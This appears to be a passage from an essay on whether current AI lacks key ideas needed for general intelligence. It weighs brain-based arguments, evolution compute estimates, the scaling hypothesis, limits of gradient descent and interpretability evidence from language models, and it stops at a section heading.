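Zador uses the bound to argue that AI researchers overrate learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that evolution has already tuned, and that learning builds on it. For example, rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on their surroundings.

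He calls compressing all this into a genome the "genomic bottleneck", and he thinks it may be useful because it favours general wiring rules over narrow fixes. The human genome could have been bigger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times its size.

If Zador is right, training a neural network has to do the work of both evolution, an outer loop that runs over generations, and learning, an inner loop that runs within one life. Some of the huge amount of data that language models need would then substitute for evolution, so needing it wouldn't show that their learning algorithm is bad. This weakens Benson-Tilsen's complaint about data somewhat but can't fully answer it, because evolution can pass on at most 775 megabytes of information, none of it about category theory.

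Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether useful innate ability fits through such a bottleneck. They used a large network to perform a task and a small network to represent the genome. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, and the small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its imperfect copy as the large network's starting weights in the next generation. They repeated this 500 times for handwritten digits.

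The large digit network had 636,010 parameters and the small networks that encoded it had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. When built from this "genome" and given no further training, the large network classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one and 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% when fully trained. Compressed networks for two video games also played well from the first episode.

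However, the CIFAR-10 networks didn't learn any faster. They started further along the same learning curve as a randomly initialised network. Transfer to other tasks gave mixed results. Starting from the digit network made learning to recognise clothes slower. But the first two layers of the compressed CIFAR-10 network helped more with photographs of house numbers than uncompressed copies of those layers did. A simulated cheetah also adapted faster to stronger gravity if its network had gone through the bottleneck, because the uncompressed networks had learned odd tricks, such as gliding upside down, and had to unlearn them first.

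A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), reports a similar result for networks with feedback connections, which performed equally well on two tasks with far more compressible weights.

Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments make Zador's account of innate behaviour more believable, but they reveal little about missing learning algorithms. People chose the network designs, and gradient descent trained both the large and the small networks. The procedure could find better starting weights but not a better learning algorithm, because the algorithm was fixed. The researchers suggest optimising learning rules together with wiring in future work.

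### The cortex as a single learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the theory of the brain, thinks one big thing is missing. He argued in 2025 that the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and is the main source of human intelligence. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have long speculated that these units are copies of one basic circuit. In support, Zador cites the close similarity between the wiring of the visual and auditory cortex, but also notes that each area has its own peculiarities.

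Byrnes starts from the genome bound and adds that not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and us. Yet people with the same unmodified brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to tasks on the African savannah. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the neocortex do, and none has led to a simulation with any practical use. He argues that a correct and complete theory would give us a program that could see, talk and do science, so there must be an important learning algorithm that nobody has found.

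He also believes that language models lack this algorithm, and that no amount of extra training or surrounding software will make up for its absence. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, and he says a language model trained from scratch without any grammatical text would never start producing grammar. A commenter pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which neural-network agents in a shared environment developed tokens with recognisable meanings. These tokens fell far short of Nicaraguan Sign Language, but the experiment suggests that part of what Byrnes attributes to the brain's algorithm may come from communicating with others.

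If Byrnes is right, as few as one idea could be missing. He guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, that someone could train it on about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. Byrnes is one of the firmest critics of language models, but his view gives little reason to expect a long wait, because someone could find a single missing idea at any time.

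The uniformity of the cortex is decent evidence that it has some general learning method. It is much weaker evidence that the method is a single idea, since a circuit with six layers and many cell types could combine several. It also doesn't show that transformers lack the method, because they too repeat one kind of block. Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Byrnes declines to argue for his claim that language models won't scale to superintelligence, even though most of his forecast depends on it.

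### Drives and the rest of the brain

Some people accept that the cortex is fairly uniform but think AI is missing something found elsewhere in the brain. One commenter on Byrnes's argument, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), thought that the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same type of thing, because both build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, language models mainly lack a counterpart to the circuits beneath the cortex, and AGI will be a language model with added parts.

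Byrnes also gives those circuits an important role. In an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he describes one brain system that learns a world model and plans with it, and another that calculates the rewards that steer the first. But he expects engineers to invent the learning system and then add their own rewards by trial and error. So he and the commenter largely agree on what the two systems do, but disagree about which one engineers still have to invent.

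Animals clearly have innate biases that steer learning. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, as Zador notes, and human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. If general intelligence needs many such biases, including ones for curiosity or for attending to speech, the list of missing pieces could be long. But each piece would be small, and researchers could work on many at once. In the waiting-time formula, $k$ would be large, the rate would be high, and there would be few sequential bottlenecks, so finding all the pieces may take less time than making two discoveries on the scale of gradient descent.

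### A scaled-up primate brain

Comparison with other primates seems to support the view that scale is enough. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected for a primate with its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of cortical neurons to neurons elsewhere in the brain. It stands out only in how many neurons it has. The review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts that number at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans. Such a brain may also have evolved with little genetic change. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes its size and structure mainly to fast fetal growth that continues into early infancy, which evolved through changes to a few regulators.

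A raw count of neurons isn't enough, though. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is heavily involved in movement. The rest of the brain had only about 6 billion.

The human brain isn't a perfectly proportional enlargement of other primate brains either. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex, compared with 17% in chimpanzees. It also reports that the human neocortex as a whole is the size one would predict from other primates. The larger prefrontal share could reflect a new arrangement of old parts, or it could be what happens when a primate brain gets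 bigger.

If scale explains most of the difference between apes and people, the step from one to the other needed few new algorithmic ideas, perhaps none. But evolution was scaling up a brain that already worked. Anyone who claims that no ideas are missing from AI has to show that the transformer corresponds to the ape brain rather than to a much earlier design that would have gained little from being bigger.

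In one online exchange, a critic of the scaling hypothesis asked whether there was any group of animals whose brain plan evolution had to discover before scaling could produce general intelligence. His opponent said there wasn't, because large and capable brains evolved separately in primates, whales, elephants and some birds, and even octopuses are quite intelligent. He attributed the human leap to language and culture, which let each brain learn from earlier generations. If he is right, the relevant architecture was fairly easy to find, at least for evolution. But all his examples except the octopus are vertebrates, which inherited much from a common ancestor.

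Zador suspects that the gap between AI and a mouse is larger than the gap between a mouse and a person, and he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle missing from a mouse's. In 2019, he could also point out that neural networks couldn't match a four-year-old's language. Language models have since done so without first gaining a mouse's abilities. This counts against his view that those abilities come first, though the models may still have skipped something that further progress will require.

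### Rerunning evolution

Some people also argue that engineers don't need the ideas to build AGI. Evolution produced general intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, so a big enough computer could repeat the process. The amount of computation this takes would then be an upper limit on the amount needed for AGI.

Ajeya Cotra estimated this amount in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which compares the cost of AI with computation in nature. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor had about the computing power of a nematode worm and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) every second. Over about a billion years, which she rounds to $10^{16}$ seconds,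 that makes

$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

She gave this anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety.

The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times larger. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, closing the gap would take

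$$\frac{\log_{10}(2 \times 10^{14})}{\log_{10} 5} = \frac{14.3}{0.70} \approx 20 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, four to six times a year, gives between 18 and 24 years.

Fivefold growth is unlikely to last that long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, which it expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. It also notes that once the top companies use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the gap would take 36 years to close.

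Cotra's figure also covers only the animals' brains, and Sempere objects that a simulation would need an environment too. One reply to Sempere's essay suggested that simple games might be enough. Cotra allows 10,000 operations a second for each animal's brain. An environment that used as many per animal would only double the total, but it would be very crude. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects larger estimates. One of them accounts for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question, so intelligence might not evolve in a typical rerun. The table shows how long growth from Grok 4's level would take to reach each total.

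| What the estimate covers | FLOP | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains only (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ | 20 | 36 |
| Whole Earth, estimated from thermodynamics | $10^{45}$ | 26 | 46 |
| Brains only, with the largest allowance for luck | $10^{47}$ | 29 | 51 |
| Whole Earth, molecule by molecule | $10^{60}$ | 48 | 84 |

Even the rerun of evolution that needs the least computation therefore doesn't support a forecast of AGI by 2030. It does count against very long forecasts, if computing power keeps growing and the simulation would work.

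Cotra's "lifetime anchor" is based on the computation that one brain performs while growing up. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the lifetime estimate assumes that most of the computation needed for intelligence goes into running the learning algorithm, while the evolution estimate assumes that most goes into finding it. One childhood takes roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used more than a thousand times that. The two anchors differ by a factor of about $10^{17}$, so the computation needed depends mostly on how much of evolution's search people can skip.

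Benson-Tilsen doubts that they can skip it just by buying computers, partly because each generation has to follow the one before. Extra processors let you simulate more animals at once, but they don't shorten the sequence of generations. To simulate a billion years of evolution in ten years, a computer would have to finish each simulated year in about a third of a second.

He also objects to calling evolution brute force. He argues that it searches many dimensions of design at once and uses ideas already present in genomes and ecosystems. Rerunning it faithfully takes an enormous amount of computation, but simplifying it to save computation may remove the dimensions in which the solution lies. The genomic-bottleneck experiments are a small example of this trade-off. Replacing natural selection with gradient descent reduced the computation they needed, but fixing the learning algorithm in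 advance ruled out discovering a new one.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats $10^{41}$ FLOP as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every shortcut fails, because nobody knows which dimensions mattered. Benson-Tilsen agrees that people will be able to make AGI with far fewer resources than evolution used, once they have the missing insights.

### Whether engineers will work as evolution did

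Byrnes thinks that rerunning evolution is the wrong picture of how AGI will be developed, even if it would work. *Against evolution as an analogy*, written when GPT-3 was the leading language model, describes that picture as an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searching for an inner one. The outer algorithm does the real design work while people watch without understanding it, and the inner algorithm alone is the AGI. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to a repository of source code, and learning within a lifetime to training. In this comparison, engineers take evolution's place by writing the code.

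One of his reasons is that people directly invented every well-known learning algorithm, just as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without breeding generations of simulated ones. He also argues that automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers, which have to capture what trucks look like from every angle. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and he thinks they work by a few general principles, so people should design them. He argues that an algorithm that emerged from a search as a tangled black box would also run far more slowly, because neither programmers nor their software tools could work out how to optimise it.

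Byrnes acknowledges an exception to the claim about history. Training gave GPT-3 something like a learning procedure of its own, which learns things in earlier layers and applies them in later ones. He replies that AGI needs a different type of learning, in which a mind keeps changing its own model while it works on a problem, so that what it learns in the first five minutes is available for the next five. He may be right, but then the argument depends on what AGI requires, and the history of inventions adds little to it.

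He also assumes that the learning algorithm is simple enough for people to design. If human learning instead depends on thousands of small adjustments that evolution made, automated search and handing the work to AI systems both look much more attractive. Byrnes dismissed the second option in 2025. He expects language models to remain useful research tools, like search engines, but not to find the new algorithm by themselves.

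## Whether ordinary training produces high-level structure

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree about how many ideas are missing, but both expect that people will have to discover them. According to the scaling hypothesis, this is unnecessary because training a large network already searches through an enormous number of possible algorithms, and with enough data and computation it should find the ones that general intelligence needs.

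### The scaling hypothesis

A few pioneers of neural networks held this view decades ago. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern was the first to state it fully, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 used an architecture from 2018 and was 117 times the size of GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability nobody had designed.

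According to Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, they only need to train ever bigger networks on more varied data. Sophisticated behaviour then emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind at the time, researchers still have to find the right algorithms, one brain module after another, but each module gets better with scale.

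Gwern's argument that prediction leads to reasoning starts from how the error shrinks during training. A model that treats every possible byte as equally likely needs 8 bits to pin down the next character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People need roughly 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the remaining gap consists of everything that writers take for granted, such as whether a character in a story is still alive, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer.

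Such errors barely affect the average. Gwern gives the example of a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle eating ice cream. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" wastes one bit on that word, which comes to

$$\frac{1}{73} \approx 0.014 \text{ bits per character.}$$

A model can therefore score well on average while missing most of what we would call understanding. Gwern expects the last small improvements to require the most intelligence.

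He also explains why a network would learn a general method. It could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a procedure for addition takes up, so with little data it is easier to memorise. Internet text contains far too many sums for that, and past some point predicting them with the procedure takes less space. Something similar happened with agents that learned video games. Those trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, but those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

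Gwern says the argument about prediction never convinced him before GPT-3. The argument shows that a perfect predictor of text would have to reason, but not that real training would ever reach that point. There might not be enough text in the world, models might go on absorbing facts forever, or abstraction might need a different architecture. GPT-3's results changed his mind, and two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up. But when he asked in 2020 what new abilities a given drop in error would bring, he said he didn't know and hadn't heard of anyone who did. The scaling curves predict the error well but give almost no information about which structures produce it.

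### The bitter lesson

The history of AI gives the hypothesis some support. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says that building in knowledge always helps in the short run, but that the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress.

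He concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or other agents. He thinks they should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Benson-Tilsen thinks such meta-methods are missing. He says that evolution, individual people and science arrange feedback and explore possible structures in many ways that AI researchers haven't tried, though he admits he can't see how these would combine to produce a general intelligence.

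Sutton's own examples fit this view quite well. Somebody had to invent self-play and the statistical models that won in speech recognition. Sutton also notes that modern vision systems still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. His lesson counts against hand-coding a world model, but it leaves open whether gradient descent on a transformer is already general enough, because "search and learning", the two methods he recommends, are broad families that include many algorithms nobody has written yet.

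### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Defenders of scaling sometimes point out that a big enough network can compute practically anything with the right weights, but this doesn't show that training will find those weights.

Critics also confuse a model's architecture with the algorithms its weights implement. Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, complains that a transformer with 70 billion parameters stays a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. But the transformer's weights could implement a decision tree, just as they can implement an induction head. We can't tell from the fixed architecture whether training would produce one.

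Parity is the clearest example of a function that a network can represent but doesn't learn. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, labeled by whether it has an even or odd number of 1s in a fixed set of secret positions. If those positions are the first and third, for example, 101 is even and 100 is odd. The network is trained on random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones.

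In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a small network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units on this task. They proved that such a network can compute any parity of $d$ bits, but training worked less well as the strings got longer. At around 30 bits, no reasonable amount of training got the network to do better than guessing.

The trouble is that parity gives no partial credit. Flipping any one of the secret bits flips the label, so a guess that gets all but one of the positions right predicts the labels no better than a coin. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this fact to bound how much the gradient can depend on the secret:

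$$\operatorname{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

The left side is the variance of the gradient over the $2^d$ possible secrets, for any fixed weights, and $G$ bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, $2^d$ is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically at most $G/32{,}768$. With 100 bits, it is less than $G/10^{15}$. The factor of $2^d$ is the same for every architecture, so a bigger network doesn't help.

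Yet a different algorithm solves the problem easily. Each labelled string is a linear equation modulo 2 with $d$ unknowns, so ordinary algebra can usually recover the secret from slightly more than $d$ random strings. The obstacle here is the learning algorithm, not the size of the network or the amount of data.

The result depends on not knowing which of the many parities is the target. A suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits when that is the fixed target. The proof also assumes a tiny error in each gradient. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) objects that this doesn't rule out success by ordinary training on random examples, since the right algorithm could reconstruct the secret from the gradients on individual strings. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that gradient descent could learn random parities from carefully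 chosen starting weights, even if whoever chose them didn't know the secret. If so, the designer would have supplied the missing algorithm in those weights.

Most of what people know, unlike parity, improves prediction even when only partly learned. A rough grasp of grammar helps, and a better one helps more, so gradient descent can learn grammar in small steps. Nobody knows whether this also holds for the concepts that reorganise a whole field of science. They might improve prediction only once nearly all their parts have been learned.

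A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggests a way round the problem. They showed a network several small pictures, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When they graded only the final answer, training was slow, and with enough pictures the network made no progress in 20,000 training steps. When they also graded it on the slope of each line, it did far better after only 2,500 training steps. A structure that is nearly impossible to learn from final answers alone can be easy to learn when the data also provides feedback on the intermediate steps.

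### A workspace that nobody designed

The best recent evidence that ordinary training can produce high-level structure comes from research on the internals of language models. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, proposes that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something that plays the same role as this workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

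At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The researchers measured how a small change to this vector would, on average, affect what the model outputs there or later. They computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. Applying $J_\ell$ and then the model's usual output step to a vector gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them. They call this method the Jacobian lens.

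One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The top answer changed to match the replacement 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned final word "fight" for "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". The model had therefore selected the rhyme in advance, and the rhyme influenced which words came before it.

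A workspace should also make the same content available to many processes. The researchers used the same swap to replace "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength.

Routine processing seems to bypass the workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question about it, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question's words. When the question asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers got much the same pattern with eight passages.

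The researchers tested whether any strong representation of a concept would have these effects, even outside the workspace. They used a separate method to find the representation of the unspoken step in each of 90 questions, then split it into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the lens part fixed.

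An organisation that determines which concepts a model can report and reason with is higher-level than an induction head, and it counts against the idea that training on text yields only narrow tricks. Gurnee and colleagues also describe important differences from the brain. In the model, information passes through the layers once instead of circulating in loops, and no clearly separate processors compete for access to the workspace. Most of the 192 swaps failed at normal strength, especially those involving number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may miss how the model represents them.

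The phrase "nobody designed" also understates the designers' contribution. People designed the residual stream, a shared memory that every layer can read, and training filled it with organised content. This fits the strong scaling hypothesis well, since it assumes a suitable architecture, but gives no reason to think that every architecture would work.

Dehaene and Naccache, who both helped develop the neuroscientific theory, describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the work changed, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so other people can try the method, but this falls well short of an independent replication of the main experiments.

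### Fractured representations

Correct answers don't guarantee good internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The activity of every unit inside the network can also be drawn as a picture.

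One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program mutated the networks behind them to make the next generation. The networks started small and gained units and connections as they evolved, and nobody was trying to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the first one's architecture random weights and training it with gradient descent until its picture was effectively identical.

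The two networks had almost nothing in common internally. The Picbreeder network became symmetrical in its early layers and had separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network showed no left–right symmetry until its final output. Changing one weight of the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one weight of the trained network just distorted the picture. The same differences appeared with two other Picbreeder images, and with networks that used more standard units.

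Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changes to one feature disturb others that should be independent. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues argue that more data may have hidden the fracture without repairing it. They also cite research showing that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for numbers of about that size.

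The skull experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about language models. First, a network that has to draw only one picture gains nothing by representing symmetry, so on Gwern's argument we should expect it to memorise. Kumar and colleagues propose training on two, four, eight and eventually trillions of skulls, and accept that the network might at some point switch to a unified representation. Second, the test that changes one weight at a time favours Picbreeder. Its users could make progress only when a mutation led to another interesting picture, so they unknowingly selected for networks in which changing a weight does something sensible, whereas training by gradient descent did not select for this property.

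The evidence from language models is also thin. It rests partly on three attempts at each prompt, and if a fractured model can behave perfectly, behaviour alone can't show that a model is no longer fractured. The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues are a better test because they intervene inside the model. If Claude represented France separately for capitals and for languages, changing a single vector should not have changed both answers. The swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words, which is consistent with the rule of thumb for addition. Large models may well be unified in some areas and fractured in others.

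Kumar and colleagues are more persuasive about where fracture could come from. In Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and a face before the skull, so each discovery built on the last. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may form a separate, makeshift arithmetic for use in calculus. People ignore material they aren't ready for, and can later notice that two ideas are the same and merge them. The researchers see no clear equivalent of this deliberate reorganisation in language models. They also don't think gradient descent is the only cause. In earlier work, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target image without people guiding it.

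*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture in causal terms, in which two representations can agree on all observed data yet disagree about the effects of an intervention. An experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues the same year illustrates the same worry. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately, then trained it a little further to output the forces on them. If the model had already represented gravity, this brief training should have been enough for it to arrive at Newton's law. But the formulas that best fitted the forces it predicted were not Newton's, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

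However, the task did not require working out forces. A planet going round one star follows an ellipse, so you can predict its position by continuing the ellipse, which is roughly what Kepler did decades before Newton. That shortcut would have failed if the data had included several bodies pulling on each other, or a spacecraft firing its engine. The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without finding the deeper law, but it leaves open whether more varied data would lead a model to that law. Still, scientists often have to work with narrow data, and Newton's achievement was to find the law that explains the ellipses.

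### Whether text teaches the process of discovery

People also dispute whether the text that language models learn from contains enough information about how discovery works. Gwern thinks that everything people write relies implicitly on logic and causality, so a model that predicts it well enough must learn them. Benson-Tilsen doubts that published proofs reveal much about how mathematicians found them, and borrows the analogy of trying to work out the insides of a metal-casting machine from commodity prices. The prices do depend on the machine, so this might work in principle, but it would be a terrible way to learn about casting.

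Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also distinguishes originating an idea from copying it. He says that children largely form the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word to it, while language models don't form concepts this way. He suspects, without much confidence, that training on examples produces only structure close to the data.

Demski's best counterexample is an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and the models could sometimes write out its code, which was not in the training data. Demski imagines extending this until AI systems have drawn every conclusion that follows from human knowledge, by deduction or by generalising from examples. The experiment shows that a model can turn scattered examples into explicit knowledge. But the models could express the answer in an existing programming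 language, and Benson-Tilsen asks whether they can invent the terms they need when nobody has yet.

The experiment with sloping lines suggests a position between the two. Textbooks, worked solutions and forum arguments contain many intermediate steps, and training rewards a model for predicting each of them. This should let models learn many kinds of reasoning that would be hopeless to learn from conclusions alone. Training doesn't help in this way with steps that people rarely write down, such as how they came to try one idea after dropping another.

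### How later training raised the ceiling

Demski once argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, because the training data come from humans, and Demski conceded the point. He now bases his argument on a change in what companies train on, which he describes as raising a ceiling.

A model trained purely by imitation can at best match what people are able to write in large quantities. Companies then began collecting human ratings of answers and training models to produce the kind people preferred. The limit became people's ability to recognise a better answer, which is often greater than their ability to write one. Demski notes that the real limit was lower, because the system that scores the answers learns human judgement imperfectly and raters often work in a hurry. In reinforcement learning on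 checkable answers, a program grades the answers, so nobody has to be able to write or even recognise the solution in advance.

Raising a ceiling doesn't mean that training will reach it. In the method from Mirtaheri and colleagues, which compares sixteen attempts at a task with their average, a batch in which every attempt fails equally teaches the model nothing. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, a batch contains at least one success only about

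$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

of the time. If the model's chance of success is practically zero, the grader is as uninformative as the gradient in the parity task. Training therefore has to start from something that the model can already do occasionally, and move towards harder problems as it improves.

Ordinary training can produce a lot of skill. AlphaZero, for example, started with random play and eventually surpassed every human player. Benson-Tilsen accepts that its network must have learned some structure but doubts that it learned much, or that this structure includes many interesting mathematical concepts.

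The method also needs a grader. Mathematics has an unusually good one, since a computer can check a formal proof, and Demski's account fits well with the new proofs that AI systems produced in 2026. But a proof checker can't test whether a new definition was worth making. Mathematicians sometimes take years to find that out, and most sciences have no quick check even for results. Demski is counting on skills learned on checkable problems to carry over to these cases. He says such skills do carry over to some extent, because models trained this way also improve on many tasks outside their training.

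## How current systems perform on new problems

Demski expects the skills that models learn on checkable problems to carry over to other work. Performance on problems unlike those in the training data shows how far they do. It also bears on Benson-Tilsen's third premise, that there is no strong evidence that people already have most of the ideas behind general intelligence. When he defended that premise in mid-2025, the best AI systems failed at puzzles that most people can solve, but by the end of 2026 the best systems had nearly mastered them.

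### Concepts that can change

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen writes that language models have "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding". He accepts that a model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, up to a point. But he thinks it can't reshape a concept to fit a new context, which people can do. For example, someone who knows only ordinary numbers can learn that there is a number whose square is −1, give up the rule that squares are never negative, and keep most of the rest of arithmetic.

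He told a commenter that a model would have to understand things deeply to change his mind. It would have to find new instances of an idea, revise the idea to fit new facts, and work out what fresh evidence implies for it. A single good analogy wouldn't persuade him. He also counts ideas that aren't new to the world, as when a child works out for herself what a chair is.

He adds that more training gives a model more of these partial concepts, but only with far more data than a person needs. He expects the same of a model that never stopped training, if it learned in the same way.

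### The missing update

When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, the machine may be more intelligent than we thought, or the task may have required less intelligence than we thought. Benson-Tilsen says people drew the first conclusion from language models and mostly forgot the second, which he calls the "missing update".

A small calculation shows how the two conclusions compete. Let $g$ be the probability, before the test, that a system has most of what general intelligence requires. Let $r$ be the probability that nothing can do the task without general intelligence, and let $s$ be the chance that a narrower system succeeds if the task allows it. If a generally intelligent system always succeeds, and $g$ and $r$ are independent, then after a success

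$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)(1-r)s}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 90% and $s$ is 30%. Someone who gave the system a 5% chance of being generally intelligent should now give it 64%, and should lower their confidence that the task requires general intelligence from 90% to 57%. Someone who started at 1% should now give it 25%, and should lower their confidence about the task from 90% to 23%. Two reasonable people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same result.

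Demski agrees that language models surprised him in this way. He had expected such fluent conversation to come with more understanding. But he also takes seriously the possibility that people have not failed to update their views. The first aeroplanes lacked most of what people imagined would come with flight, which arrived later. On this view, people were right to associate conversation with general intelligence, and their only mistake was expecting everything at once.

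### The ARC puzzles

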